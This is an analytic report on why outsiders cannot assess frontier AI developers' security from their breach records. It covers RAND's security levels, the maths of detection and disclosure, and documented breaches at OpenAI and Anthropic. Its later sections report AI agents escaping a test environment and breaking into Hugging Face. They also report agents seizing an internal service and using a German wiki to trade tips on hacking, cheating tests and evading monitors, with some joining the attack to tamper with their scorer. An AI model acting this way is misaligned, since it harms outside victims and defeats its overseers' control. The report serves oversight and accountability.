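# Why outsiders cannot judge an AI developer's security by its results, and what is disclosed instead

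## What is being protected and what counts as evidence

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are expensive to build and could be used to do harm, and all three companies say they guard theirs carefully. A bank that builds on such a model, an official who oversees it or a citizen who reads about it may reasonably ask how they would know whether the company's models are safe from theft.

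AI developers publish policies and descriptions of their controls, and some hold security certificates, but they publish very little about how those controls performed when attacked or tested. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the security by its results. A company may not know the results itself, because a careful thief leaves no trace. It may know them but be unable to publish them without breaking a contract or helping the next attacker. Or it may prefer to keep them private. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of much of the field's vocabulary, the American research organisation RAND (2024) accepted that developers hold information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". It was also concerned that, if a theft would hurt people far beyond the company, one security team's private view of what is good enough affects all of them.

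### Assets and attackers

Most of the discussion concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND concentrated on weights because producing them takes costly data, computing power and research. In 2024 it cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the architecture, the model's structure before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block.

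Research secrets take up far less space than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work on weights to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. They are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen techniques are less immediately useful than stolen weights, since the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use them, but a thief without these could sell the techniques to somebody who has them.

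A developer also holds its users' data and runs the internal systems on which staff train and test models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, lists a developer's critical assets as its most capable models, its research and software, and the models' inputs and outputs. An attacker who collects enough outputs can train an imitation of a model, and one who alters the inputs can poison the model or plant a hidden backdoor in it. A developer could therefore keep all its secrets and still have failed, if someone had secretly tampered with a model during training.

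Outsiders cannot see some of these assets. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that companies use models internally for months before releasing them, and that a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason never to release it. A foreign state trying to catch up may therefore gain the most from stealing a model that customers don't know about.

Likely attackers include amateurs, criminal groups, rival firms, foreign intelligence services and the company's own employees. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about research secrets named human intelligence as their top concern, which covers bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and employees who talk too freely at conferences.

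The newest entry on the list is the developer's own AI. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself outside the developer's systems as "a distinct form of insider threat", whether an outsider has compromised it or it pursues aims its developer never intended. They expect defences against states to help here too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more ordinary and probably more common way for an AI to expose secrets, in which a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show a confidential technique to an employee not cleared to see it.

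### RAND's five security levels

Saying that something is safe from theft means little without specifying the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
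| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
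| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers' budget grows a millionfold from the top of the table to the bottom, so moving up one level requires a substantial improvement in security. No level is a guarantee, and the wording becomes more tentative at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the gravest attacks.

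SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In 2024, RAND also judged SL5 impossible to achieve, at least for now. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware.

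A security level also applies to a particular asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use one scale for weights and another for research secrets, and they think a company might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. The claim "We meet SL3" is therefore incomplete unless the company says which asset it covers.

Outsiders cannot reliably place a company on the scale. Delaney and Acharya thought it impossible to say exactly where each developer stood, although Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with SL2. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate and that nobody states the answer publicly.

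### Input, process and outcome evidence

Suppose a patient wants to know how likely she is to catch an infection in a certain hospital. She could look up its cleaning budget, its hygiene rules and perhaps an inspector's view of whether the nurses follow them, or how many patients caught an infection there last year. The budget helps her only if spending more makes the hospital cleaner, and the rules help only if they work against the germs present there. The infection rate is direct evidence of her risk, provided the hospital looks for infections and counts them honestly.

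Evidence about a developer's security divides in the same way:

- Input evidence concerns what the company spends on security, in money or staff.
- Process evidence concerns the controls and procedures it has and whether people follow them: encrypted weights, say, or a rule that two people must approve any access to them.
- Outcome evidence concerns what happened when somebody attacked or tested the defences. Breaches, losses and test results belong here.

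Security tests can produce both process evidence and outcome evidence, and the two are easy to confuse. A company's announcement that outside experts regularly test its security is process evidence, because it shows only that a procedure exists. What the testers managed to reach is outcome evidence. RAND's measures for SL3 include testing by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. A developer could truthfully announce that it had hired such a team without revealing whether the team managed to steal the weights.

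RAND defines each of its levels by an outcome, namely which attacker would probably fail. Nobody can observe that directly, so RAND also gave each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts considered the minimum for reaching it. The benchmarks cover only process, and RAND was careful not to equate them with the outcome, describing them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

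The size of the gap depends on the attacker. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A list of controls is therefore a fair substitute for results when the attacker is a lone opportunist, but a weak one when the attacker is a determined state, whose attacks have the gravest consequences.

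Published test results also need careful reading. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely lets a reader tell the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. They write about safety testing as much as security, but the same problems apply to security results. "Our testers did not reach the weights" could describe a team of ten working for months, or one consultant who had a week and was not allowed to try the most obvious way in.

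### Breaches, model-caused incidents and two kinds of test

Public reports often use "security incident" for two different kinds of event. In a breach, an unauthorised person gets into the developer's systems or obtains its secrets. Delaney and Acharya recount that in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In a model-caused incident, the developer's own AI gets into systems or data it was not meant to reach. For example, an AI agent might find a stray password while working on a task and use it to open another team's server. That would be a model-caused incident even if no outsider was involved and no secret left the company.

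A breach is evidence of how well a developer keeps intruders out, while an incident caused by a model is evidence of how well the developer contains its own systems. A developer might be good at one and poor at the other, and a single count of "incidents" would hide the difference. Brundage and colleagues separate the two in their proposal for auditing developers, placing the theft of a model or user data under information security and a model's pursuit of the wrong goal under unintended behaviour.

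Some cases belong to both. A saboteur could break in while a model is still in development and alter it so that it passes its safety tests but misbehaves months later. The public would see what looked like a model-caused incident, when the cause was an unnoticed breach. Outsiders would have little chance of telling which it was unless the company investigated and published what it found.

The term "red-teaming" is also ambiguous. In ordinary computer security, a penetration test is a commissioned attempt, limited in time and scope, to find ways into a system. A security red team goes further and imitates a real attacker against the whole company, including its staff and buildings. AI developers also use "red-teaming" to mean testing how a model behaves, in which people type requests to see whether they can coax it into giving dangerous help, such as instructions for a weapon. A company can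 report thousands of hours of this testing without having checked whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

The two kinds of test overlap somewhat. RAND's list of routes to the weights includes prompts that trick the surrounding software into running an attacker's code, and methods for reconstructing or imitating a model from its answers. These all go through the same interface that customers use, so someone testing a model's behaviour could stumble on a way to steal it. But when a company says that experts "red-teamed" a new model before release, it is safest to assume they tested its behaviour unless the company says otherwise.

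### Listed and unlisted developers

People often explain the shortage of evidence by saying that AI developers are private companies. "Private" can mean either that the state does not run the company or that the public cannot buy its shares on a stock exchange. All the leading American developers are private in the first sense. Listed companies have some legal duties to inform shareholders, so an argument about disclosure that holds for an unlisted developer may fail for a listed one.

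That second group has shrunk quickly. Meta is listed, and Google DeepMind has long belonged to a listed company, Alphabet. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anything written before then about Anthropic as an unlisted company needs rechecking.

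OpenAI has also taken steps to go public, but has postponed its listing. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the draft registration document that a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It had not decided on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as giving safety work, and how the industry and governments can cooperate on it, among his reasons. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts the likely date in 2027. Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI now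 has neither listed shares nor a listed parent.

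## Why a record without breaches proves little

When a developer goes a year without announcing a breach, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept every thief out, lost something without noticing, or noticed and kept quiet.

### Detection and disclosure

The public learns of a theft only if somebody detects it and then either the company discloses it or somebody leaks the news. Theft of a file is harder to detect than theft of most other property, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the developer's models keep working as before.

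Let d be the chance that somebody detects a breach, and r the chance that a detected breach becomes public. The chance of hearing nothing, given that a breach has happened, is then:

P(no report | breach) = 1 − d·r

How much silence should reassure an outsider also depends on how likely she thought a breach was beforehand. Suppose she put the chance at 10% for the coming year, and suppose d is 0.5 and r is 0.4. (These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.) In 1,000 such years, 100 would have a breach, of which 20 would become public and 80 would stay hidden. Adding the 900 years without a breach gives 980 silent years, and 80 of those, or 8.2%, would have a hidden breach. A year of silence therefore lowers her estimate from 10% to 8.2%, which is hardly enough to change a decision.

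With d and r both at 0.95, about 90 of the 100 breaches would become public, and only 1.1% of the years with no reported breach would have had one. Silence can therefore be good evidence that no breach occurred, but only if the company detects and discloses nearly all its breaches.

The calculation assumes that nobody reports a breach that never happened, and that d and r are the same for every breach. The second assumption is doubtful. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident investigators, covers intrusions they investigated in 2025. The victim's own staff noticed first in 52% of cases, an outsider alerted them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%. None of these figures is an estimate of d, because Mandiant cannot investigate an intrusion that nobody has detected, but they show how often victims learn of a breach from somebody else.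 In ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time because they wanted to be paid, whereas a spy who has copied a model's weights has every reason to stay quiet.

Quiet intruders also go unnoticed for longer. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean operatives working in IT jobs. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average. A company could honestly report a year without breaches while such an intruder was still inside. Because companies commonly keep activity logs for 90 days, it might have no record of how the intruder got in by the time it found out.

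For an AI developer, d will also vary with the asset. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes limits on how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. These limits make it easier to catch someone copying the weights but would do little to expose the theft of a research idea.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting at Anthropic disabled both the filters meant to stop contractors from getting help with biological weapons and the logging of suspicious requests. This lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 people. It was a failure of misuse controls, not a theft, but it shows that an empty log may be weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still sensibly concluded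 that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

The best evidence on r is older and comes from listed companies in general. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) compared attacks from 2010 to 2015 that companies had disclosed with attacks that outsiders had uncovered. Share prices fell by 0.7% on average in the month after a company disclosed an attack promptly, and by 3.6% in the month after outsiders exposed one it had kept quiet about. The researchers inferred that companies hide the worse attacks. Investors might instead have been punishing the concealment, but other measures of severity, such as the number and type of records stolen, showed the same pattern. Outsiders are also probably more likely to uncover large attacks, so small hidden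 ones may be missing from the data, and this bias is harder to exclude.

Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclosed an attack once there was about a 40% chance that investors already believed it had happened. This is a threshold for disclosure and is unrelated to the illustrative r of 0.4. Companies followed by fewer stock analysts were more likely to keep quiet about attacks. An unlisted developer might therefore be less likely to disclose them, although one as closely watched as OpenAI may struggle to keep secrets anyway. Disclosure law has also changed since 2015, so r may well be higher now.

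If these patterns hold for AI developers, d and r are both lowest for the breaches that matter most. A ransomware attack will probably end up in the news. A foreign intelligence service that copies the weights may never be noticed, and a company that does notice has strong reasons not to disclose the theft. A record without breaches is therefore decent evidence against ransomware attacks but very poor evidence against this kind of theft.

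### Five clean years

A longer record without breaches is still weak evidence of good security, even if every breach becomes public. Suppose a developer has the same chance q of a breach each year, and the years are independent. Its chance of five clean years is (1 − q)⁵. If q were 45%, that would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, statisticians rule out a value of q only if it would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. Five clean years are therefore compatible with any yearly chance of a breach up to about 45%.

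The company may be far safer than that, but no one can tell from its record. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 29 clean years, and OpenAI was founded only in 2015. Pooling the records of five developers with five clean years each would lower it to about 11%, but that limit would apply only to the group's average, which does not help a customer choose between them.

With imperfect detection and disclosure, the limit can disappear. If only 20% of breaches become public, as in the first example above, a company breached once every year would still have a 33% chance of going five years without a public breach. An outsider may have good reasons to think a developer is much safer than this, such as its capable engineers and strict controls. Those reasons are evidence about inputs and processes, and the clean record adds very little to them.

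### Can anyone show that a system is secure?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no amount of data would be enough to resolve these difficulties. Calling a system secure, he observes, means that certain bad things will not ever happen to it. A breach refutes this claim, but nothing can confirm it, because the breach may not have happened yet. Herley mentions having used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes somebody who insists that a thief will guess it one day.

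Because nobody can observe that a company is secure, no observation can show that a security measure is unnecessary. For example, refuting the claim that a company is insecure unless two people approve any access to the weights would require finding a secure company without that rule. A single theft from a company that follows the rule, however, would refute the claim that the rule is enough. New attacks can therefore justify adding measures to a list of recommendations, but no observation can justify removing one. This objection applies to RAND's lists of minimum measures for each security level, though the lists may be very good.

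Comparing companies that use a security measure with companies that don't would not necessarily show whether the measure works. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Rare attacks also make a defence's effect hard to detect. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, detecting the effect would probably require watching millions of users for several years, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to watch.

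No sensible engineer claims that a system is secure against everything forever. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) holds that every security claim refers to a given system and model of the attacker, and that people can test its consequences and refine it like a scientific theory. For example, one could test the claim that "three professional criminals with $10,000 could not copy these weights within a month" by hiring three suitable people to try.

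Researchers have tried measuring security in this way for decades. *Conference Report* (1996), an account of a meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment by two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They assumed that a system is more secure if it takes more effort to break into, and had students try to breach one. The times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. At that rate, the system had about a 14% chance of going eight hours under such attacks without a breach. The result covers only students attacking one system, but another group of students could have contradicted it.

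Herley accepts much of this reply. He proposes stating a time interval and the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. He warns against vague conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", since one can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. His argument is also about proof, and evidence that falls short of proof can still be useful, as the drop from 10% to 1.1% showed. He is right that nobody can confirm that a system is "secure", but a developer could still make and test many narrower claims.

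A narrower security claim may not cover what a real attacker does. When the American standards agency NIST was choosing a new encryption standard in the 1990s, one candidate, DFC, came with mathematical proofs that it resisted certain attacks. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* notes that other researchers then attacked weakened versions of DFC using methods outside the proofs' assumptions. DFC's designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added value. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) argues, more hopefully, that each counterexample lets engineers bring their assumptions closer to reality. That is a good way to improve software, but for an AI developer the counterexample could be the theft of its best model.

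Even a tested security claim goes out of date. Pavlovic (2015) writes in *Towards a Science of Trust* that "every security claim has a lifetime", because somebody may later try an attack the earlier tests did not include. That lifetime may be short at a company that changes its models, software and data centres every few months.

Anthropic's claim about the security of its own weights is partly testable. In its February report, the company says it built its protections to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The claim excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, a small number of groups with state-like resources, and sophisticated insiders. This is much more useful than "our models are secure", and candid about the gravest threats. But "most" allows exceptions, so the company could describe a theft by one criminal gang as bad luck.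 The claim also gives no budget or time period for an attack. RAND's description of an SL3 attacker includes both, so it would be easier to turn into a test. A single failed attempt would still prove little, for the same reason that one year without a breach does, and commissioned attacks have other limits.

### Incident counts

A string of reported incidents is also weak evidence of bad security. The number of breaches the public hears about is roughly the number that happen multiplied by d, the share that are detected, and r, the share of those that are reported. A high count may therefore come from poor defences, or from good detection and honest reporting. If one developer suffers four breaches over a decade and three become public, while another suffers twenty and two become public, a customer who compares the public counts will choose the second developer, which had five times as many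 breaches.

Model-caused incidents present the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had reported three incidents in July in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. A developer that reviewed none of its runs would have had nothing to report, and would have looked better. There may also have been more than three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, asked which models and period the review covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no others.

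A developer can even add to its own count of recorded incidents by disclosing its problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about Anthropic publishing a risk report that mentioned earlier incidents. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may have had gaps just as large, but comparing entries in the monitor would not reveal them.

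A count of breaches is more informative when the company explains how it discovered each one and how long that took. Ten intrusions that the company's own staff noticed within a day would be a better sign than two that outsiders reported after a year.

### Attackers who adapt

A life insurer can predict next year's deaths fairly well from last year's, but past breaches are a weaker guide to future ones because attackers adapt to defences. When a company closes the easiest way in, they look for the next easiest. In Mandiant's investigations, phishing by email fell from 14% of initial infections in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by telephone, against which automated filters are much less useful, rose to 11%. A company that tracked only malicious emails might have concluded that it was getting safer.

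A developer's early years without a breach also cover a period when its models were less capable and fewer people wanted to steal them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, highlights several reasons Anthropic gave for expecting protection to get harder. Developers keep adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights can also become more attractive as developers check their customers more strictly and make it harder to train an imitation from a model's outputs. A low rate of attempted theft while imitation was easy may therefore be a poor guide to the rate once imitation becomes hard.

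AI is also changing what attackers can do. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malicious software and evade detection tools. Better evasion lowers d, so a record without breaches becomes weaker evidence of security just as attacks become easier to mount. Mandiant, however, still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures. That finding covers only one past year and has the same weakness as any other past record.

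Herley notes that changing tactics usually takes attackers some effort or money, so they do not switch instantly or without limit, and estimates based on past behaviour can still be useful in practice. But older evidence should get less weight, whether the record is good or bad. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications showed that its defences had a hole at the time, but it is weak evidence about whatever the company has built since.

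## Which breaches and incidents have become public

Six cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are public in enough detail to show when the event happened, when the developer found out and who told the public. The developer was the first to disclose the event in only two of them. Neither company was publicly traded at the time.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Who spoke first | What stayed unsaid |
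|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI's staff forum | 2023, by April | By April 2023 | July 2024 | Unnamed insiders, through the press | Which designs the hacker saw |
| Unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | From 7 April 2026 | Undisclosed | 21 April 2026 | The press | Whether Anthropic already knew |
| Theft of credentials from OpenAI's code repositories | 11 May 2026 | By 13 May 2026 | 13 May 2026 | OpenAI | What the credentials gave access to |
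| OpenAI agents' message board on a German wiki | Spring 2026, for about two months | Undisclosed | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers and the press | What OpenAI knew, and when |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, the victim | The instructions OpenAI gave the agents |
| Three cases of unauthorised access by Anthropic's Claude models | Earlier test runs | On review, by July 2026 | July 2026 | Anthropic | Whether there were others |

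The table includes only incidents that someone has noticed and made public, so it does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic have had more incidents than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Three breaches

In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff at an all-hands meeting, and also told the board, that a hacker had broken into the online forum where employees discussed confidential work. The public learned of the breach fifteen months later, when The New York Times reported it, citing anonymous sources. The hacker copied details of OpenAI's designs from forum posts but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*.

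The executives reportedly did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They reportedly did not tell law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government, so national security was not at stake. The first reason is a poor test for a frontier developer, because a company that applied it consistently could also stay quiet about the theft of its model weights, which are among the assets a foreign state would most like to steal. The second reason relies on the victim's judgment of whether a hacker works for a foreign government, which the authorities are usually better placed to determine.

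Some employees worried that a state could exploit a similar weakness. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former technical manager, said OpenAI fired him after he raised security concerns with the board, which OpenAI denied. The public learned of this breach only because insiders were unhappy enough to talk about it.

The Mythos case became public faster, but again through the press. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On the same day, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access without permission. Bloomberg News reported this two weeks later. The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune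 (2026) reported that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor.

Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web added that the company had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Anthropic did not say whether it had known about the access before Bloomberg's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed two weeks of unauthorised use of one of its most closely guarded models or knew and chose not to disclose it. The breach was in one respect less serious than a theft of weights, because a developer can end access through a supplier's systems by closing the account but cannot cut off someone who has a copy of the weights.

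OpenAI disclosed a theft from its code repositories within two days of the attack that led to it. On 11 May 2026, a hacking group planted malicious code in TanStack, a free software library that many programmers build into their products. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack was part of a wider campaign that affected more than 170 software packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) says that the code infected two employees' devices and that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal repositories. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company began replacing the certificates and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

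OpenAI also disclosed that, after an earlier attack of the same type, it had started to introduce protections that would have blocked the malicious download, but these had not yet reached the two devices. It said it had found no evidence that the attackers had touched user data, production systems or intellectual property. It had hired a forensics firm to help with the investigation but did not name the firm or publish its findings, so outsiders cannot check how thorough the search was.

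OpenAI disclosed this incident much better than the forum breach, and it may well have become more open in three years. But it also had little choice, because Mac users had to act and the attack on TanStack was already public. Neither reason applied in 2023, and neither would apply if somebody quietly copied a research document. Prompt disclosure in May 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI would disclose the theft of a secret if customers were unaffected.

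### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident caused by AI models is also the one OpenAI has called the most severe it has seen. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as many separate agents in an environment that OpenAI had meant to be closed, but they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

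Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. From a log of more than 17,000 events, it had determined that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack. It did not know whose system it was or which model was behind it, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had also told law enforcement, unlike OpenAI in 2023.

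The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating an alert about odd activity inside its systems, which at first had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also come across OpenAI's systems in its own inquiry. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. These dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

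One day from discovery to disclosure is fast, but OpenAI's first statement was incomplete, and the company called its findings preliminary. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the activity on its own network. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported the same day that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. That was a natural reading of the statement, but it gave OpenAI too much credit. OpenAI connected the activity to the attack nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

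On 28 July OpenAI updated its account to say that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also said that the more powerful of the two models, which it had called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In a further update in August, it reported that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

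The most damaging additions concerned the weeks before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages through an internal software service since May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same type of test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the service, took it offline and tightened the rules. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

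So the information existed inside the company on 21 July, though perhaps not among the people who wrote the statement. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages in early July. In a case like this, the estimate of d depends on what counts as detection. OpenAI's tools detected something wrong at least twice before the break-in, but nobody connected these detections until Hugging Face had gone public.

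The two companies' reports also differed in how much a reader could check. Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, while OpenAI published a short update (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's eventual report was longer, at 37 pages, but it contained none of the code and system records that Hugging Face had included, and it left out the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Without the instructions, outsiders cannot tell how much the researchers' wording encouraged the behaviour.

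OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They read roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

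OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain the answers to their test, but the investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Agents trying to hide cheating from a scorer are arguably more worrying than agents looking for answers, and someone who read only the July statement would not have known about this motive.

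The investigators could not determine how well OpenAI had protected its systems, because OpenAI had limited them to examining the agents' behaviour, mostly in the week of 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report as reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment and stated that, apart from redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but almost no evidence about the excluded questions.

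### Incidents that surfaced later

By the end of July, OpenAI's review had found more cases of agents leaving their test environments, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. In its 28 July update, OpenAI mentioned the few accounts that its models had entered during other tests, but said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. That may have been correct, but it did not rule out many smaller, less severe incidents.

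One incident involved DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. For about two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents used it to swap tips on cheating in tests, hacking and avoiding human monitors, making more than 15,000 edits. Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break in, and the harm to its owners was closer to vandalism than to theft. When moderators started deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

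The public learned of this on 4 September from independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, and from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two researchers had found the edits by searching the open web. They had some luck, because the agents had chosen a public website and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Outsiders would have been far less likely to find the same messages on a private server.

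OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) presents evidence that the company had known earlier. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or systems linked to OpenAI. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than denying that anyone had. It did not say what it had known or when.

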